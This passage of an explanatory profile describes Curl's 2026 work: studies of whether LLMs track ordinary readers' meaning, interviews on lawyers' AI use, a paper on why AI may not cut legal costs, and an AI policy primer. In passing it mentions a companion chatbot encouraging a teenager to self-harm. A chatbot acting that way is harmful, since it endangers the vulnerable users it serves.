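Requiring the same judgment in all nine forms is a demanding standard. One form asks whether the model disagrees that someone is *not* covered, which is hard for people to answer too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios, but a lawyer who wants a particular answer needs only one wording that produces it.

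The experiment also compared two versions of six models, one with only pre-training and one that the developer had also post-trained to follow instructions. The table shows how closely each version's answers tracked people's, using the question form that suited that version best. The measure, R², runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Pre-training only | With instruction training |
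|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.10 | 0.06 |

GPT-4, which had been through more post-training than the others, reached 0.60. So post-training often brought models closer to ordinary readers, contrary to what the "delve" example might suggest. But it could also distort their answers badly. On the basic question, the pre-trained Llama 8B found coverage in 80 scenarios, while the instruction-trained version found it in none. This supports the broader worry about how much depends on a developer's choices.

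Purushothama and colleagues consider GPT-4's error rate too high for a court. They also report a more favourable study by Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez concluded that LLMs can track the public's reading at least as well as courts do. The two papers judge similar error rates by different standards. An error in every five or six answers looks bad for a tool that is supposed to settle a question, but less bad if judges misread the public just as often.

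These models are now several generations old. In a follow-up, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but still matched human answers poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews this research, describes leading models as less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still capable of implausible answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (January 2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein concluded that LLMs are not yet fit for judges' chambers. They found the results in favour of LLMs brittle and often arbitrary, and questioned whether the methods measure what they are supposed to.

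Other recent results are better for LLMs. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the model's answers and the real ones. The model might have seen the survey's results in training, a problem that Kruse discusses.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) checked models against a known answer by removing a negotiated term from real contracts and asking people and LLMs to predict it from the rest. Laypeople succeeded about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and LLMs 88%. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' score fell to about 60%, still better than any human group.

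Predicting a missing term is a different task from reporting how the public understands a word. A high average score also wouldn't show whether a developer had altered its model's answers only for disputes about its own contracts. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, which would let the parties to a contract agree on a model. This would answer part of Curl's objection, because both sides would have accepted the developer's influence. It wouldn't work for statutes, because the people a law governs don't get to choose the model.

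## Legal services, AI policy and his latest known position, 2026

For *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a guest article in the newsletter Understanding AI in January 2026, Curl interviewed 10 lawyers, from junior associates to senior partners, at seven of the top 20 law firms in Vault's ranking. Existing surveys disagreed widely about how much lawyers used AI. Thomson Reuters found that 28% of law firms were actively using it, while Clio, a legal software company, reported that 79% of legal professionals used it in their firms.

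Curl's interviewees weren't hostile to AI, but several said that checking its work took too long. One senior associate used Microsoft Copilot for an analysis that was vital to a case, so he asked a junior colleague to double-check it. The check took more time than Copilot had saved.

Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to analyse some contracts by hand, and an AI tool does it in minutes. She saves about three hours if she can confirm the answer in one. But if a mistake could cost her client millions, she may have to reread every contract and save no time, and a better model won't help her until she trusts it enough to check less.

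This explains why the first four lawyers Curl spoke to all mentioned email as a good use of AI. They already knew what they wanted to say, so they could quickly see whether a draft was right. Another associate recommended AI for "the first and last pass" at a document. The lawyer will catch mistakes in a rough draft during later edits, and by the end knows the material well enough to reject bad suggestions. Checking is hardest in between, when lawyers decide which arguments to make. One partner had noticed more AI use among corporate lawyers than among litigators, whose opponents look for errors to exploit.

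How clients pay also affects how much lawyers use AI. A firm that bills by the hour may lose revenue when its lawyers work faster, while a firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the savings.

Curl's ten interviews offer possible reasons why lawyers hold back, but they are too few to establish how common each reason is. All ten lawyers worked at elite firms, so their habits may be a poor guide to those of a solo lawyer who handles evictions. Curl also relied on their accounts of how they spent their time instead of measuring it. An appellate lawyer with 30 years' experience commented under Curl's article that the interviewees were underestimating the best models. Some interviewees had never tried certain tools because colleagues had called them bad, and Curl advised lawyers to retest tools they had written off. Models have improved a great deal since January 2026, so complaints from that month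 are weak evidence of their current quality.

### Outputs and outcomes

Curl's next publication considered what would happen if lawyers adopted AI widely. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, published by Lawfare on February 12, 2026, Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan argue that advanced AI won't by default help people get the legal results they want for less money. Kapoor was a Ph.D. candidate in computer science at Princeton. He and Narayanan, Curl's former thesis adviser, had developed the view they call AI as Normal Technology, which the paper applies to law.

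According to this view, AI changes society as fast as institutions adopt it, not as fast as its capabilities improve. Narayanan illustrated this with electricity on the podcast by Rozenshtein and colleagues. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam with electric power. They needed about 40 years to get the full benefit because they had to change their factory layouts and how they hired and trained workers.

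Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products, workers learn to use the products, and finally organizations change their rules and business models. He thinks the last stage is the hardest. He is optimistic about AI in the long run, but thinks its effects will take much longer to arrive than many others expect.

Lawyers produce outputs, such as briefs and contracts, but clients want outcomes, such as a favourable settlement. If AI makes briefs cheaper but winning takes more of them, the client may pay as much as before. Curl and colleagues identify three bottlenecks to making outcomes cheaper with capable AI: regulation, adversarial dynamics and human involvement.

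### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means giving legal advice or doing legal work without a licence. In some states it's a felony. The definitions are vague, so a company can't be sure whether it breaks the law when its chatbot answers a tenant's question about her lease.

This hurts people sued by debt collectors, for example. Collectors filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. New York offers a simple form for responding, but it includes an option to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, and in 2022 it won a court order protecting them from charges of unauthorized practice of law (UPL). A federal appeals court overturned the order in September 2025,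 ruling that the lower court had applied the wrong First Amendment test.

Curl and his co-authors worry that AI companies will face similar trouble. They point to LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork and has faced UPL lawsuits for years. After one suit in Missouri, it agreed to compensate customers and change its business. But on the podcast, neither Curl nor the host, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, knew of a UPL suit against a major chatbot. Narayanan said he used chatbots all the time to review contracts. So in February 2026 the rules threatened such uses more than they prevented them.

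People who consult a chatbot also risk losing confidentiality. Two days before the paper appeared, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect 31 documents a defendant had created with an AI tool, even though he later shared them with his lawyers.

Another set of rules generally prevents anyone but lawyers from owning law firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose work the paper draws on heavily, argues that this keeps small firms inefficient. In a 2017 Clio study, lawyers did billable work for 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day and spent most of the rest on administration and finding clients. They collected payment for 1.6 hours, which at the average rate of $260 an hour comes to about $416 a day before expenses. Hadfield thinks larger businesses with central billing and marketing could offer legal help for $30 to $50 an hour.

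Rozenshtein objected that AI could do the administrative work without any change in who owns the firm. Curl agreed, and said this showed how much AI can help where UPL rules don't apply. The paper makes the same concession, which could be an important exception because these small firms serve ordinary people. Narayanan was more cautious about using AI to find clients, since every firm would use the same tools to compete for them.

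Rozenshtein also raised the usual defence of UPL rules, that they protect consumers as licensing does in dentistry, though he suspected that they mostly protect lawyers. Curl replied that some licensed lawyers give terrible service and that many people face eviction or divorce without any lawyer. His reply is a good argument that the current rules leave people without help, but it doesn't show that looser rules would protect them from bad advice.

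The paper has some evidence on that from Utah and Arizona, which have let companies offer legal services under looser rules. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total. But Curl and his colleagues argue that clients find it very hard to judge the quality of legal work, even afterwards. If so, many clients who got bad advice may never have realized it, which makes the low number of complaints less reassuring.

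### When both sides have AI

The paper's main historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the two sides share evidence. One side requests documents, and the other searches its files and decides what it must hand over and what it may keep confidential. Either side can make this expensive for its opponent, by requesting too much or by burying the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. The law professor Charles Yablon described a case in which one side printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, so the opposing lawyers could barely read them and felt sick. Such tactics can work because the side with higher costs tends to accept a worse settlement.

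Digital search made documents easier to find, but computers also created many more documents to request and review. If software cuts the cost of reviewing a document from $1 to 10 cents while the number of documents rises from 100,000 to a million, the bill is still $100,000, and neither side is any closer to winning. Judges may allow this growth because federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, and cheaper review makes a broad request look more reasonable.

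Curl and colleagues give these figures:

- Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs, in cases with over $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.
- Discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it.
- A trade association of civil defence lawyers estimated that parties produce over a thousand pages in discovery for every page that appears at trial.

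The paper acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that it's difficult to say what digitization caused. The increase from $66 million to $115 million is about 74%, but it covers all litigation costs, and the companies may have faced more or larger lawsuits. Big companies and their lawyers also have an interest in showing that discovery is a burden. Still, the figures show that total costs can rise while searching gets easier, which is enough to support the paper's modest claim that savings aren't automatic.

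Contracts have also grown longer. Merger agreements went from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. John Coates, who measured the increase, thinks the additions were useful responses to new legal risks, so the extra length may not be waste. The authors consider contract work less adversarial than litigation because negotiators can create value for both sides.

The arms race argument applies only when both sides are able to fight. One reader of the paper objected that most people of modest means have no lawyer, so any help from AI would narrow the gap between them and their opponents. The debt cases support this objection, because a defendant who uses a chatbot to file a response no longer loses automatically, and the collector may decide that a small debt isn't worth pursuing. The argument is more convincing for disputes between two large companies.

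Another reader described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a document and then paid a lawyer only to review it, at a fraction of what a full consultation had cost. The authors replied that they expected AI to lower costs for simple work with no opposing party, such as drafting a will, and had never meant that it couldn't.

The better models released later in 2026 don't settle the question, because Curl and his co-authors already assume that AI can do legal tasks well. A proper test would compare what clients pay for a whole lawsuit or divorce before and after both sides adopt AI, which surveys of how many lawyers use AI don't measure.

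### The time judges need

Even if AI makes legal work almost free, judges will still need time to decide cases, and companies will still need time to understand what they sign. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold, an estimate the paper calls very rough but conservative. Judges could then take longer, make it harder to sue, or delegate more work. Some state courts overwhelmed by debt cases have already handed those cases to assistants.

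Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI. One of their reasons is that private companies influence AI systems, a point for which they cite Curl's 2025 article on ordinary meaning. They say their preference for human involvement is a value judgment, not an empirical claim.

Rozenshtein doubted that most people would insist on a human judge outside criminal law and other serious matters. Curl suggested separate tracks, with human judges for the most important cases and AI arbitration for minor ones if both parties freely agree. Narayanan was firmer, saying that humans should make decisions such as Brown v. Board of Education, which ended legal segregation in public schools, no matter how well an AI might write them. He said that making such decisions is part of being "in control of our own civilization".

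Rozenshtein also wondered why the bottlenecks should be removed at all, if they keep AI from taking over the law. Narayanan partly agreed, and was glad that the legal profession has to choose to let AI in. But he thought the profession should allow more AI than it does now, for example to help public defenders get more done.

The paper discusses many reforms, most of them older than today's AI, and doesn't commit to any one of them. These are the main ones:

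| Reform | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New UPL rules | Trained nonlawyers, and perhaps AI systems, could give some legal help | Current rules are vague and differ between states |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Companies try new services under looser rules while regulators watch the results | Lawyers and business groups have asked courts to limit them |
| Regulatory markets | The government licenses private regulators, which compete to oversee legal services | Regulators might compete by demanding less |
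| Neutral experts and special masters | Court appointees assess technical evidence or manage discovery | Judges decide whether to use them, unless Congress requires it |
| AI arbitration | Parties choose a faster decision by AI | Companies often force arbitration on consumers |
| More judges | Courts can hear more cases | Cost and political disagreement |

Arizona and Utah show how much depends on local courts. In Arizona, whose supreme court kept its reforms, the number of companies and nonprofits authorized under the new rules rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. In Utah, the number fell from 39 to 11 over the same period after the court tightened its requirements.

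Adding judges would be expensive. Arbel calculated that moving all the money for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the $9.4 billion federal court system would increase the system's capacity by at most 30%. He thinks capacity would probably have to double. Curl and his co-authors are more hopeful and suggest taxing legal services or the investors who finance lawsuits.

### A guide for lawmakers

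In March 2026, the Institute for Law & AI published *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer by lead author Curl and Rozenshtein. They note that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They think the label "AI legislation" hides how different these laws are. The press has called both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI laws, although Colorado's is about biased decisions and California's is about catastrophic risks.

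The primer asks lawmakers to answer three questions:

1. Which harm do they want to address? It lists six kinds: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm.
2. What should shape the law? It gives seven factors: whether to prevent harm or respond to it, whether to strengthen defences or restrict attackers, the effect on concentration of power, how blunt the measure is, whether anyone can enforce it, who can avoid the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool at all.
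3. Whom should the law target? The seven stages run from chip companies through cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers and companies that deploy AI applications to platforms such as Amazon and TaskRabbit, and finally users.

According to the primer, when a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the harm is hard to establish because heavy use can look like addiction, the company holds the data on use, and many other things affect a person's mental health. Prevention matters more than compensation because the injury may be irreversible. Restricting chips would be far too blunt, since medical research uses the same chips. The company that runs the chatbot is the natural target because it controls the design and can probably prevent the harm most cheaply.

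Curl and Rozenshtein describe several ways to regulate such companies. Texas requires parental consent before minors open accounts on some services. British gambling sites must show players how long they have been playing, and chatbots could do the same. Bereaved parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, and a California law stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots. But age limits require age verification, a ban may take support away from people who have no therapist, and rules about what a chatbot may say can conflict with the First Amendment.

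In this example, the method gives a fairly clear answer about whom to regulate, but not about whether to choose reminders or a ban. The factors can also conflict. Making models freely downloadable spreads power more widely but makes misuse harder to stop. Two lawmakers could follow every step and still disagree because one fears powerful companies more than terrorists and the other fears terrorists more.

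The authors accept this and state that the primer "does not advocate for specific policy positions", but it does take a few. It recommends strengthening defences over restricting dangerous capabilities "where possible", partly because restrictions can concentrate power and make AI less useful. Its list of harms omits environmental damage and copyright, and has no separate category for AI that escapes human control, although the introduction mentions bills on "rogue AI systems".

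Curl presented both projects in his slides on AI policy and the legal system. The slides are undated but cite the primer, so they probably date from March 2026 or later. In them, Curl adds a useful step to the method, saying that before designing a new law, lawmakers should check which existing laws already cover the harm and who can enforce them.

The slides also sort views of AI's future by whether AI will be good or bad and whether it has precedents, such as the internet, or is a wholly new "machine god". Curl calls the four resulting camps normalists, skeptics, accelerationists and safetyists. He adapted the scheme from the "AI Triad" of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. In the slides, AI as Normal Technology is a response to predictions of superintelligence, but Curl isn't placed in any camp. On the podcast, he valued the normal-technology view mainly as a guide to where people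 who want AI to do good should focus their efforts.

### Latest known position

Curl also advised the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, on its strategy for AI grants. In April 2026, a Berkman Klein Center profile described him as a consultant to the foundation and a third-year law student, but didn't mention what he recommended. By June, his website listed the MacArthur work in the past tense and said he was finishing his J.D.

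That is the latest reliable record of his position. Lawfare's author page still showed his outdated biography in July 2026, and no later record was found confirming his graduation or naming a new job, clerkship or fellowship.
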